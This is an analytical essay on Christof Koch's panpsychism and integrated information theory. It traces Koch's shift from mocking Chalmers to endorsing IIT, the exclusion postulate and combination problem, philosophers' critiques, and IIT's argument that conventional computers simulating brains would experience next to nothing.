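# Christof Koch's panpsychism and which systems it counts as conscious

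## How Koch came to call himself a panpsychist, up to January 2014

Christof Koch is a neuroscientist who holds that some very simple physical systems, such as a proton, have a trace of experience. In his later writings he also holds that a conventional computer has none, even if it behaves just like a person. He bases both views on a single theory, which he did not invent and which he came to after mocking a rather similar idea.

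Koch became known for his search for the basis of consciousness in the brain. A system is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that system. A dog in pain is conscious in this sense, and a brick presumably is not. According to Nautilus, Koch began working in the 1980s with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Until Crick's death in 2004, the two published on the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies particular experiences. They set aside, for the time being, the question of why any brain activity should come with experience at all.

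Panpsychism is the view that mind or experience is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. In its classical form, it holds that everything physical, or every basic constituent of it, has a mental aspect. Histories of the idea, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, start with Thales in the sixth century BCE, who thought that things with minds move themselves and gave magnets as an example. Modern arguments for panpsychism often work by elimination. If mind belongs in the scientific picture of the world, then either it arises out of mindless matter, which philosophers call emergence, or it was there all along. Most twentieth-century thinkers who faced what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy terms the "dilemma of emergence versus panpsychism" chose emergence.

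### What Φ measures

Koch came to panpsychism through integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The theory holds that an experience is identical to the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system. Roughly, this is the pattern in which the system's parts affect one another, to the extent that dividing the system would destroy that pattern. Φ (phi) measures how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts, and a system with zero Φ has no experience.

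Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, starts from a photodiode, a simple light sensor, facing a screen that is either on or off. The photodiode has two possible states, so it generates one bit of information when it registers light. A person who sees the same lit screen generates vastly more information, because they rule out darkness and every other image the screen might have shown. But having many possible states cannot be enough for consciousness. A camera chip made of a million such photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks the camera is conscious. The chip lacks interaction between its photodiodes, so one could slice it into a million pieces without changing the picture.

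To turn this into a number, Tononi divides a system into two parts, A and B. He replaces the outputs of A with random noise and measures, in bits, how much of that noise shows up in the behaviour of B. He does the same from B to A and adds the two results. He repeats this for every other way of dividing the system in two, and finds the division across which the parts influence each other least, after correcting for their size. The sum for that division is Φ.

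Two photodiodes side by side on the chip have a Φ of zero, because noise in one doesn't affect the other. Two equally simple elements, with two states each, have a Φ of 2 bits by the 2004 formula if they are wired so that each copies the other. Noise in the first sends one bit to the second, and the second sends one bit back.

Tononi has since revised the formula, but Φ still depends on finding the weakest link. Under IIT, only a complex has experience. A complex is a set of elements whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. In 2004 complexes could overlap, but a later rule, the exclusion postulate, forbids it.

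### From a proton to the whole cosmos

Koch was once skeptical of such ideas. At a conference in Tucson in 1994, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that information might be a fundamental property of reality, in which case even a thermostat might be a little conscious. The science writer John Horgan, who was there, recalls in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* that Koch confronted Chalmers at a reception, called the hypothesis untestable, and asked why Chalmers did not simply say that the Holy Ghost comes down and makes brains conscious.

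By June 2008 Koch was writing with Tononi. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008), they expected that people would "eventually" create consciousness artificially. In the summer of 2009, Koch presented IIT on his own in a Scientific American column, *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness*.

Most of that column is about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet people who lose it stay conscious. Koch attributes this to the cerebellum's regular wiring, which keeps its Φ low. He turns to panpsychism near the end. The definition of Φ is not limited to nerve cells, so the molecular interactions inside a single cell also have some Φ, at least in principle. Koch writes that even a single proton, which consists of three quarks, will have "a tiny amount of synergy, of Φ". He concludes that IIT is "in this sense" a "scientific version of panpsychism".

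In the best-known report of this passage, from 2023, Horgan has Koch conjecturing that a proton might possess a "glimmer of consciousness". "Glimmer" is Horgan's word. Koch wrote that the proton will have Φ, which is a stronger claim than "might". He left readers to infer that it has experience, an easy inference on a theory that equates Φ with experience.

Koch did no calculation to support his case for the proton, and by his own account he could hardly have done one, since the same column describes computing Φ for a roundworm with 302 nerve cells as out of reach for all of Google's computers. He also doesn't say what would count as the states of a quark, or how one would feed noise into one quark and measure the effect on its neighbours. The evidence then available came from human brains. In an experiment that The New York Times (2010) described, Tononi and his colleagues delivered a magnetic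 pulse to the heads of volunteers and recorded the brain's response. In waking brains the response spread widely and lasted 295 milliseconds. Under a sedative it stayed in a much smaller region and lasted 110 milliseconds. IIT predicts this result, but so would any theory that ties consciousness to widespread communication within the brain, and the result has no bearing on quarks. Koch, who told the newspaper that IIT was "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness", was extrapolating to the proton from the theory's definitions.

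Koch went further in his 2012 book, *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*. On page 132, he calls IIT "an elaborate version of panpsychism" because it treats consciousness as fundamental rather than derived from simpler elements. He describes protons and neutrons as each "an infinitesimal integrated system" and writes, "The entire cosmos is suffused with sentience." He includes the air, the soil and the bacteria of the gut. The philosopher John Searle, who had written a hostile review of the book, quotes these passages in The New York Review of Books.

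The book is inconsistent about how far consciousness extends. Nautilus quotes another line from it, in which Koch calls consciousness an elemental property "of living matter", which does not include protons. The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he also foresees billions of people and their computers joining into "a planetary Übermind". Within a year he was denying that the United States has any mind of its own, even though its people are conscious.

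That denial came in a joint letter from Koch and Tononi to The New York Review of Books, answering Searle. They "object to certain kinds of panpsychism" and offer IIT as the precise alternative. Koch sounded more favourable to panpsychism on his own. In a March 2013 interview with Hunt (2013), a fellow panpsychist, he said that the sophisticated behaviour of animals and IIT had attracted him to "a panpsychist position". When Hunt asked why consciousness should have anything to do with integrated information, Koch replied that he could not say. He thought the question might be unanswerable, like the question of why there is something rather than nothing.

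### The argument of "Is Consciousness Universal?"

*Is Consciousness Universal?*, the Scientific American column that made Koch's panpsychism widely known, came out in January 2014 and ran in print as "Ubiquitous Minds". It reuses parts of the interview and of the letter to the Review, sometimes word for word. Koch writes, with little hedging, that a version of panpsychism "modified for the 21st century" is the most elegant and parsimonious explanation of the universe he finds himself in.

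Koch begins with animals. When his dog Ruby yelps, limps and comes to him for help, he infers that she is in pain because he behaves in similar ways when he is in pain. Injured dogs also show a raised heart rate and release stress hormones, as injured people do. Bees recognise faces from photographs, use remembered cues to find their way through mazes and tell their sisters where the food is. Language cannot mark the boundary of consciousness, since infants and people with severe aphasia are conscious without it. Anatomy does not mark it either, because only an expert with a microscope can tell a grain of mouse cortex from a grain of human cortex. Koch concludes that, until someone proves otherwise, many and perhaps all multicellular organisms feel pain and pleasure.

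This argument is strong for dogs and respectable for bees, but it weakens as the resemblance to humans fades. None of Koch's evidence is about plants or sponges, though both are multicellular organisms. He seems to have known that the argument was weak for simpler organisms. In a later exchange, *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, he called it a hunch that it feels like something to be a worm, and said that no one could yet test it. An emergentist can fully accept continuity among animals, so Koch needs a second argument to get from animals to panpsychism.

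The second argument is that experience cannot emerge. Emergentists compare experience to wetness, which one or two water molecules lack but a great many together have. Koch answers that the mental is "too radically different" from the physical to arise from it gradually. He appeals to the maxim *ex nihilo nihil fit*, nothing comes from nothing. On this reasoning, if a small brain feels no pain, there is no reason why adding neurons should produce the awfulness of a toothache.

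But IIT, as Koch presents it, implies that experience can appear where there was none. He states in the same column that disconnected neurons in a dish have no consciousness, yet according to the theory they would have some if they were connected in the right way. Similarly, Φ for the pair of two-state elements is zero before they are wired together and 2 bits afterward. Koch could reply that single neurons already have a trace of experience, as his 2009 column implies. But a neuron's trace is not a piece of the whole brain's experience, and explaining how small experiences could make up a larger one is a notorious difficulty for panpsychists, known as the combination problem.

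A critic at Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, found a reading on which Koch at least does not contradict himself. On this reading, consciousness is like a lamp on a dimmer switch, which is definitely on or definitely off and has degrees of brightness only when on. Koch rules out only a gradual passage from dark to light. This is probably the best way to read him, but he then has to give up the maxim, since a lamp that comes on was dark a moment earlier. He is left with a basic law that wherever there is integrated information, there is experience, but emergentists can have basic laws too. In *Notes to Panpsychism*, Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson (2022) ask panpsychists who rely on brute laws to get from small minds to large ones why the laws could not run directly from non-mental matter to minds like ours. Koch's law already runs more or less that way, and the critic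 at Conscious Entities concludes that he is an emergentist who has taken "the pan out of the panpsychist".

### Electric charge and the single bit

Koch uses electric charge as his model for a basic law. Electricity looked like a product of life when eighteenth-century experimenters found it in the twitching muscles of frogs, but charge turned out to be a property that elementary particles simply have or lack. An electron has one negative charge, a proton one positive charge, and a photon none. No collection of uncharged particles adds up to a charged one. Koch writes, "It is the same, goes the logic, with consciousness".

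Koch's analogy with charge partly works. Charge shows that a property can be basic, with nothing further to explain it, and still be absent from some things, which is useful to someone who wants experience to be fundamental without being everywhere. But a few lines later Koch calls consciousness "a property of complex entities", immanent in the organisation of a system, and in his reply to Sacks and colleagues he described it as "a system-level property par excellence". Charge is different, because the charge of a body is the sum of the charges of its particles, however they are arranged, whereas Φ depends on arrangement. Koch himself complains that older panpsychists could not explain why a healthy brain is conscious while the same brain, put through a blender, is not. Blending a brain doesn't change its total charge, so if experience behaved like charge, the blended brain would have as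 much of it as the healthy one. The analogy suits the classical panpsychist, who puts a little mind into every particle, much better than it suits Koch.

The blender problem is one of two flaws Koch finds in traditional panpsychism. He calls the other the problem of aggregates: if consciousness is everywhere, why does it not animate the iPhone or the United States? He answers both with IIT. Under IIT, blending destroys the integration that consciousness requires. Only "local maxima" of integrated information have experience, so there is my consciousness and yours "but nothing in between".

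Koch gives what look like three different answers to how much integration consciousness requires. He writes that "complex systems have sensation, whereas simple systems have none". He also writes that "even one bit of integrated information" brings with it "a very minute conscious experience", a point he repeats for emphasis. The third answer is that being conscious requires "a large repertoire of highly differentiated states", but one bit allows only two states.

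The first two fit together if "complex" is a technical term. Koch says he will define it, and the only definition available is having some integrated information. A system is then complex if its Φ is above zero and simple otherwise. These words no longer have their ordinary meaning, since two elements that copy each other count as complex, as does a proton if Koch was right in 2009, while a galaxy counts as simple. The large repertoire fits only as a description of rich experience like ours, because as a condition for any experience at all it would contradict the claim that a single bit is enough. Tononi had already accepted the low threshold. In 2004 he presumed that the photodiode does not see light, but by 2008 he was writing, in a line that Searle quotes in The New York Review of Books, that a binary photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness".

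### Disks, sand and the Internet

Koch then applies the theory to his laptop. Its hard disk may hold more than his lifetime's memories, but he says that none of this information is integrated. The family photographs on it are not linked to one another, and the computer does not know that the boy in them is his son. His conclusion may well be right, but his reason is poor. Photo software that groups pictures by face would link the photographs without making the disk any more integrated in Tononi's sense, which concerns physical parts acting on one another. Conscious Entities makes a similar point, that a database cross-referencing the whole Library of Congress would not be much of a candidate for consciousness.

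Koch says that heaps of sand, galaxies and black holes have no experience because nothing integrates them. This is a retreat from his 2012 book, or at least from its rhetoric, because the book said there was sentience in the soil. The two claims are compatible if the soil's particles and bacteria have experience but the soil as a whole does not, though the book's word "suffused" would then be a strange choice.

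Koch repeats his 2009 position on silicon almost word for word. He says that nothing in IIT favours brains over circuits, and that if the causal relations among transistors and logic gates give rise to integrated information, "the system will feel like something". His example is the Internet, which he estimates has perhaps 10^19 transistors, about as many as the synapses in 10,000 human brains. He calls the idea that it feels like something to be the Internet today "completely speculative", though "certainly conceivable". He had been surer ten months earlier, when he told Hunt that "it feels like something to be a bee or the Internet".

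Koch's new caution was wise. His own example of the cerebellum shows that a large number of components does not guarantee consciousness, so the 10^19 transistors add little support to the case. How they act on one another would matter, but he doesn't estimate that for them or for an ordinary computer. The disk he dismissed is only storage, and in January 2014 he did not say whether a processor running a program is conscious.

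## How integrated information theory departs from classical panpsychism

John Searle objected to panpsychism partly because it sets no boundaries on consciousness. In his January 2013 review of Koch's book, he wrote that consciousness "cannot spread over the universe like a thin veneer of jam", because there has to be a point where one person's consciousness ends and another's begins. Koch and Tononi agreed, and their theory differs from classical panpsychism mainly in having a rule for finding those boundaries.

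Searle also objected to the theory's use of information. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* quotes him pointing out that his own sentences make sense only to someone who can interpret them. If information exists only for a conscious observer, saying that consciousness consists of information does not explain consciousness.

Koch and Tononi (2013), in *Can a photodiode be conscious?*, replied that Searle had the wrong kind of information in mind. They meant "differences that make a difference" to the system itself, whether or not anyone is watching, and not the information of communication theory, whose meaning depends on the people who send and receive the signals. For boundaries, they gave the rule that Koch repeated in his January 2014 column, that only local maxima of integrated information exist.

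Searle's rejoinder in The New York Review of Books starts with Tononi's claim that a photodiode is conscious. To Searle, this looked like a reductio ad absurdum of any theory that implies it. He added that the photodiode "by itself knows nothing", and that the information in protons and smartphones likewise depends on an observer.

Koch and Tononi have the stronger argument about observers, because Φ depends on how a system is wired and nobody has to interpret anything to measure it. But Searle raised a further objection, which he called the deepest. He asked why a system with integrated information should "thereby have qualitative, unified subjectivity", even if integrated information can be defined without mentioning observers. Koch and Tononi don't answer this in their letter. The ASSC Forum (2013), which chose the exchange for its first online journal club, announced that all three men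 would continue the debate at a conference that July.

### What Tononi and Koch share with panpsychists

Tononi and Koch (2014) came closest to answering Searle's demand for a reason in *Consciousness*, a preprint of May 2014. They wrote that we happen to live in a universe where certain causal systems have experience, and that asking why is like asking why the universe obeys quantum mechanics. They thus treated the link between such systems and experience as a law of nature.

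In "Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?", Tononi and Koch (2015) argue that consciousness is not everywhere. The preprint, released a year earlier, had the subtitle "Here, There but Not Everywhere". They are less sympathetic to panpsychism than Koch had been in that column, though they accept its "central intuitions": experience is fundamental, it exists for the system that has it, it comes in degrees, and some very simple systems have a little. But they call panpsychism's beauty "singularly barren" because panpsychists declare mind and matter to be one without offering any laws about how minds are organised.

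Panpsychists cannot explain why red feels different from blue. Tononi and Koch hold that the quality of an experience is the shape of the system's cause-effect structure, so similar experiences should have similar shapes. Panpsychists also cannot explain why consciousness evolved. On this question, Tononi and Koch cite simulations in which simple artificial creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes. Better-adapted creatures had more integrated information in their "brains." This is decent evidence that integration is useful, but it is evidence about consciousness only if IIT is true.

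The 2015 paper changes the photodiode slightly, making it a circuit of two elements, a sensor and a memory. The change matters because Tononi and Koch require every part of a conscious system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. A bare sensor, which only passes a signal on, would fail that test. The circuit's experience would contain a single distinction, "this rather than not this". It would not be an experience of light, since seeing light as people do involves noticing, in some sense, that it is not a colour, a shape or a thought.

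Tononi and Koch grant that such an experience is nearly impossible to imagine, and they compare it to the heat in very cold matter. Matter at −272.15°C, one degree above absolute zero, still contains some heat, although for practical purposes it is as cold as matter can be. Similarly, people who wake from dreamless sleep report no experience, but some small complex of neurons in the sleeping brain probably had a Φ above zero.

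The comparison with temperatures near absolute zero shows how a quantity can be negligible without being zero, but not that consciousness is such a quantity. Physicists have instruments that work close to absolute zero, whereas consciousness researchers ultimately depend on what people report, and many systems far more complex than a photodiode can't report anything. Pennartz (2022), in *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?*, considers the main obstacle to be that no evidence confirms that photodiodes and particles are conscious, even though one can apply the concept of integrated information to them. Tononi and Koch admit that a direct test is hard even to imagine. They plan to validate the theory on healthy people, whose reports one can check, and extrapolate from there. This is reasonable, though going from a human brain to two circuit elements is an extreme extrapolation.

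### Twelve men and a sentence

In 1890, William James illustrated the combination problem, the puzzle of how small experiences could make up a larger one. He imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or are packed together, and however hard each thinks of his word, James argued that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

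Chalmers quotes more of the passage in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. James also asks the reader to pack a hundred feelings together. Each remains the feeling it was, and if a hundred-and-first feeling appeared that belonged to the group, it would be "a totally new fact" that nobody could deduce from the others. Chalmers argues that, for any group of conscious subjects, we can conceive of all of them existing, with all their experiences, without any further subject existing. If this is also possible, then the little subjects in a brain are not enough by themselves to make a person.

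A panpsychist who solved this problem would still have to explain the variety of experience. Physics has only a handful of basic properties, so one would expect only a handful of basic feelings, yet these must somehow yield every colour, smell and pain. The panpsychist would also have to explain why visual experience has its particular layout, when the physical structure of the brain looks nothing like it. Chalmers thinks a solution has to deal with all of these problems, and notes that most proposals address only one.

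James's men can illustrate two different problems. One is why a crowd has no mind although its members do. The other is why a brain has a mind if, as panpsychists believe, its parts have little minds too. Tononi and Koch treat these as a single problem, which they call "the problem of aggregates" or "combination problem", and claim that IIT solves it. But a theory could explain why a crowd has no mind without explaining why a brain has one.

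### How exclusion works

Their solution is the exclusion postulate, the rule that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. If five elements, A to E, affect one another, one applies the rule by listing every set that might count as a system, from pairs such as AB to all five elements, and calculating Φ at each set's weakest link. One then does the same for larger and smaller units, such as neurons or molecules, and for longer and shorter time steps.

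In Tononi and Koch's example, ABC has the highest result, so it is a complex and has an experience. AB, which is part of ABC, and ABCD, which contains ABC, have no experience of their own because they overlap with it. D and E do not overlap with ABC, so the rule allows them to form a small complex together.

Tononi and Koch first defend the exclusion rule by appealing to introspection. Someone looking at a blue book in a bedroom has that experience, and does not also have a poorer one without the colour or a richer one that includes their blood pressure. This seems true, but it is weak support, because if some part of my brain were having a separate, poorer experience, I would not expect to find it by introspecting. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, notes that other philosophers also find exclusion poorly supported.

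Their other argument is that if element A makes a difference as part of ABC, counting it again as part of AB and ABCD would count one causal difference several times. This conflicts with their favourite analogy, which compares experience to mass, because no exclusion rule applies to mass. A brick, half of that brick and the wall it belongs to all have mass, and nobody thinks this adds any mass to the world. In The Brains Blog's *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs concludes, contrary to Koch, that if consciousness is as fundamental as mass, then every composite of conscious things is conscious, including tables and the solar system. Roelofs argues that one could rearrange a brain into a table leg by tiny steps, and no step would be a natural place for a fundamental property to vanish.

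Tononi and Koch have a natural dividing line between one experience and several, the point where the Φ of the parts exceeds the Φ of the whole. In their example, several strongly connected model areas of cortex form one complex. As noise weakens the connections, the Φ of the whole falls until the system breaks up into five small complexes, each with a Φ of 0.19. The five still interact a little, so the larger system they form has a Φ of 0.03. Although this is above zero, it is less than 0.19, so each small complex has an experience and the larger system has none of its own.

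Φ depends on the weakest link, and the links between the five are now very weak, so their individual values of 0.19 do not add up to a Φ of 0.95 for the whole.

Tononi and Koch treat two people talking as a similar case. Each brain contains a complex with a high Φ. Speech connects the brains, so the pair also has some Φ, but much less than either brain. On their account, each person is therefore conscious, but the pair is not. Likewise, the more than 300 million citizens of the United States are conscious individually but not as a group. Nobody has calculated these values, and Tononi and Koch acknowledge that no one can do so precisely for a realistic system. The estimate is still plausible, because the neurons within a brain influence one another far more richly than two brains can through conversation.

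If we accept exclusion, IIT can explain why a crowd of people has no mind of its own. The same rule applies to brains. Some 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if a surgeon could weaken them gradually, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Under IIT, experience comes in degrees, but a system either has an experience of its own or does not.

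### When minds form, and how

IIT's exclusion postulate gives panpsychists a criterion for when there is one large experience and when there are many small ones. Under IIT, small experiences never combine into a large one, so exclusion does not explain how they could. When the whole has more integrated information than its parts, the parts stop having experiences of their own. Mørch therefore classes IIT as a "fusion view", on which the large experience replaces the small ones.

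This is a respectable answer to James's problem, because if the hundred feelings are gone by the time the hundred-and-first arrives, nobody has to explain how they could be the same thing as it. But Chalmers argues that a view of this kind gives up on building large experiences from small ones. The earlier experiences can at most cause the later one by some law. James allowed for such a law when he wrote that the hundred feelings might, "by a curious physical law", be a signal for the new one.

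IIT does better on Chalmers's other questions. Tononi and Koch hold that an experience has parts of a sort. Someone who sees a blue book distinguishes a book, a colour and a blue book, and each distinction corresponds to a group of elements within the complex and its causal power. These distinctions are not little experiences, so they raise no question about little subjects. They also let the theory match the structure of an experience to something in the brain and derive endless qualities from one kind of ingredient. But Tononi and Koch simply identify the experience with the structure, without giving the reason Searle asks for why any such structure should feel like something.

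Mørch is more generous, arguing that some panpsychists already have accounts of how minds combine but cannot say what physical relation binds the particles in a brain and not those in a table. Maximal Φ would fill that gap, and scientists could in principle look for it. Chalmers also considers this proposal but doubts that it is enough, because integration is a pattern of many simpler causal relations rather than a basic relation in physics. One would still have to explain how those simpler relations combine into the one that binds the particles. Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, also treats compatibility with IIT and an indication of how combination might work as separate requirements for a good panpsychist theory.

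I think the critics are right on the central point, which is that Tononi and Koch describe as the solution something that is only a candidate for a rule any solution would need. Still, most panpsychists don't have a candidate for that rule.

### When the group has the higher Φ

John Horgan noticed a consequence of exclusion at a 2015 workshop on IIT at New York University. If the participants communicated so obsessively that the group's Φ exceeded that of each member, the group would become conscious and its members would become unconscious "zombies". He wrote in Scientific American that the same could happen to anything from an infatuated couple to the United States.

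Tononi and Koch had already accepted the principle in a note to the preprint, where they imagine a device that connects two brains directly. If the Φ of the connected pair rose above that of each brain, the two minds would disappear and a new "über-mind" would replace them. When Koch predicted a planetary Übermind in 2012, he did not mention that it might replace individual people's minds. The device does not exist, and talking is a poor substitute for it, so Horgan's couple keep their separate minds.

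The principle is still troubling because, as Chalmers points out, it makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. Of two physically identical brains, one could be conscious and the other not, because the second sits inside a more integrated whole. Tononi and Koch also hold that a neuron that is not firing contributes to experience as much as one that is, provided that it could fire. By that reasoning, a link between two brains should count even when it is transmitting nothing, provided that it could transmit something. It seems to follow that two people could lose their separate minds while every neuron in both heads went on firing as before.

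This is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience is intrinsic. Tononi and Koch could reply that they claimed only that experience is independent of observers, and a neighbouring brain is not an observer. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, grants the problem but argues that it is not unique to IIT.

Dropping exclusion would cause problems too. In her earlier paper, Mørch concludes that nations, the Internet and galaxies would then all be conscious, since all have some Φ. So would almost any combination of neurons in one head, such as the whole brain, the brain minus one neuron, and the brain minus a different neuron. The theory would also lose its neat explanation of anaesthesia, that a person's consciousness disappears when the brain's Φ drops below that of its parts, well before it reaches zero.

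### Whether the theory is panpsychism at all

The critic at Conscious Entities who called Koch an emergentist also suspected that he was drifting towards functionalism, the view that a system with the right functional organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. That suspicion has held up less well than the charge of emergentism, because Tononi and Koch reject functionalism outright when discussing computers in their 2015 paper.

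Negro (2022), in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, makes the fullest case that IIT departs from classical panpsychism. Panpsychists who call experience fundamental usually mean that it belongs to the basic level of reality, along with mass and charge. Tononi and Koch write that the things that have experience are "not elementary particles but complexes of elements". On their account, experience depends on how the elements interact, even if it can't be reduced to them. Philosophers call this strong emergence. Panpsychists also tend to think that experience underlies the causal powers of matter, whereas in IIT causal powers come first and experience is a certain arrangement of them.

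Negro shows that an emergentist can accept IIT. His argument does not rule out a panpsychist accepting it too, because it relies on an assumption that IIT does not make, that matter at the smallest scale is non-mental. He concedes that IIT's exclusion postulate leaves open the possibility that atoms and molecules are conscious.

Mørch counts IIT as panpsychism under a broad definition, which requires everything to be conscious as a whole, have parts that are all conscious, or belong to a larger conscious whole. If protons have some Φ, as Koch believes, a table qualifies through its protons and a neuron through the brain it belongs to. A classical panpsychist would want more than this, because under IIT's exclusion postulate, a proton drifting through space would have a trace of experience, while an identical proton in the cortex of someone awake would have none of its own.

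That difference puts IIT at odds with the version of panpsychism that many philosophers now favour. This version goes back to Bertrand Russell, who observed that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. Russellian panpsychists propose that matter's intrinsic nature is experience. On this view, two things that behave differently under the same laws of nature must have different experiences. Mørch asks what would happen if silicon parts replaced all the neurons in a brain and did exactly the same job. If Φ peaks at the level of neurons, IIT implies that the person's experience would stay the same. But silicon and carbon behave differently at the microscopic scale, so Russellian panpsychism requires their atoms to have different experiences. IIT's exclusion postulate conflicts with this because it implies that the atoms in the brain have no experiences.

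Mørch suggests two repairs. The first would apply exclusion only among systems of the same scale, so that atoms inside a conscious brain keep their experiences. The second would let the material affect the qualities of an experience but not its structure. The person with the silicon brain would then see tomatoes and grass in colours that nobody else can imagine, as different from each other as red and green. Mørch admits that both repairs leave hard questions open, and either would change Tononi's theory.

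Evidence for IIT would not decide between materialism, panpsychism and dualism. Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, imagines experiments showing that human consciousness goes with maximal integrated information. A materialist could say that the two are identical. A panpsychist could say that conscious particles combine when integrated information is maximal, and a dualist could say that a special law then produces a non-physical consciousness. All three views predict the same experimental results. Goff prefers panpsychism on philosophical grounds.

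Tononi and Koch's central claim, that an experience is identical to a causal structure, is closest in wording to Goff's materialist option, although they start from experience and treat it as fundamental. When someone at the New York workshop asked Tononi whether the theory was materialist or dualist, he replied, "It is what it is." The positions differ more clearly on an isolated electron, which Goff's panpsychist counts as conscious. Under IIT, the question has no definite answer, as Mørch explains, because the theory defines Φ only for systems made up of separate elements, and physicists now generally regard an electron as a disturbance in a continuous field.

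## Whether panpsychism undermines the verdict against conscious computers

Koch is a panpsychist, but in a 2015 paper he and Tononi concluded that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing", even if it behaved just as people do and simulated a human brain down to its synapses. This may seem surprising, because someone who grants a trace of experience to a proton has no obvious reason to deny it to a laptop. In January 2014, Koch thought that even the Internet might feel like something. Four months later, he and Tononi released a preprint of the paper, which denied that a faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious.

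### Why a simulated brain would feel almost nothing

The argument starts with feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from one layer to the next and never return. Outside inputs completely determine the first layer, and the last layer affects nothing else in the network. Under IIT, every part of a complex must affect the rest and be affected by it, so neither layer can belong to a complex. Once they are excluded, the same reasoning excludes the new first and last layers, and so on until none remain. The network therefore has a Φ of zero. Yet for any network with feedback loops, one can build a feed-forward network that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs, although it generally needs many more elements and works only for computations of limited length. Under IIT, then, a large enough feed-forward network could behave like a person without having any experience.

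If IIT is right, behaviour cannot prove that a machine is conscious. This doesn't show that computers are unconscious, because ordinary computers contain feedback. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an essay in defence of IIT, concedes that they are "not strictly feedforward". Tononi and Koch also apply the argument to the deep-learning networks that find faces or cats in pictures. That is odd, because such networks are usually programs, and Tononi and Koch themselves hold that consciousness depends on the machine that runs the program.

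They next argue that a simulation has no real causal power. A computer model of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and they say a model of a brain does not produce consciousness either. In a note to the preprint, they credit a similar point to Searle, who had been their opponent the year before. Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

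The comparison with the star will convince only people who already think consciousness is like gravity. Functionalists think it is more like calculation, and a simulated calculator really does calculate. In any case, Tononi and Koch grant that the computer running the simulation is "just as real as the brain", so one still has to ask what its Φ is.

They "suspect" that the computer would "likely" break down into many mini-complexes with a low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit receives signals from and sends signals to only a few others, whereas a neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections. They also expect Φ to peak at the very short intervals of the computer's clock. They did not calculate Φ for any real computer, so the confident sentence in their abstract rests on an informed guess.

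In their notes to the preprint, they add the extreme case of a Turing machine, which can imitate any digital computer but needs only a long memory tape, a table of instructions and a moving head that reads and writes. Its causal power would reside in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. It is hard to see how any part of such a device could be as integrated as a brain.

In the same note, Tononi and Koch make an exception for neuromorphic hardware, electronics whose physical wiring imitates a brain's, as opposed to software simulating one. They see no reason why it "could not approximate, one day, our level of consciousness". Koch kept this exception in his 2019 book, which the philosophers Arvan and Maley (2022) quote in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*. He writes there that hardware "built according to the brain's design principles" might "amass sufficient intrinsic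 cause-effect power to feel like something". His objection is therefore to the way engineers wire computers rather than to silicon itself.

### Four gates and a computer of 117

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which Koch and Tononi co-wrote, compares pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which reads its instructions from memory, and it perfectly simulates the other. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay on free will that Koch co-wrote and the group later revised, describes one such pair.

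The simulated system consists of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which form a single complex with a Φ above zero. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates and does everything the four gates do, but as a whole it has a Φ of zero, which means that one can divide it without losing any causal power. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, do have a Φ above zero, but their cause-effect structures are trivial and would be the same whichever system the computer was simulating.

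That last finding counts most against the idea that the right program could make a computer conscious. If IIT is right and larger computers resemble this one, running a simulated brain instead of a spreadsheet would not change what experience there is in the machine.

Findlay and colleagues found that their conclusion does not depend on what the simulated system does, and Tononi and colleagues add that it does not depend on the size of either system. They leave aside fully neuromorphic computers and quantum computers. Applying the result to a data centre still requires assuming that engineers build large machines on the same principles as the small one. This is plausible for a conventional processor, but it is an extrapolation, and a single well-connected component could invalidate it.

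The result also depends on accepting IIT. A functionalist can accept all the calculated Φ values and still conclude that Φ measures the wrong thing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) treats the work of Findlay and colleagues as a challenge to functionalism and agrees with IIT on one point, that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself and not to "labels projected by an interpreter". But the basic structure it proposes identifies a system's internal states by their role in all the system's future inputs and outputs, so the wiring matters only as far as it affects those roles.

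### Conscious parts and an unconscious whole

Most panpsychists don't believe that having conscious parts is enough to make something conscious, though Luke Roelofs, who accepts conscious tables, is an exception. A panpsychist who finds it arbitrary to grant experience to protons but not to computers is assuming that it is enough. Tononi and Koch did not invent a special rule for machines, since they also deny experience to crowds and sand dunes.

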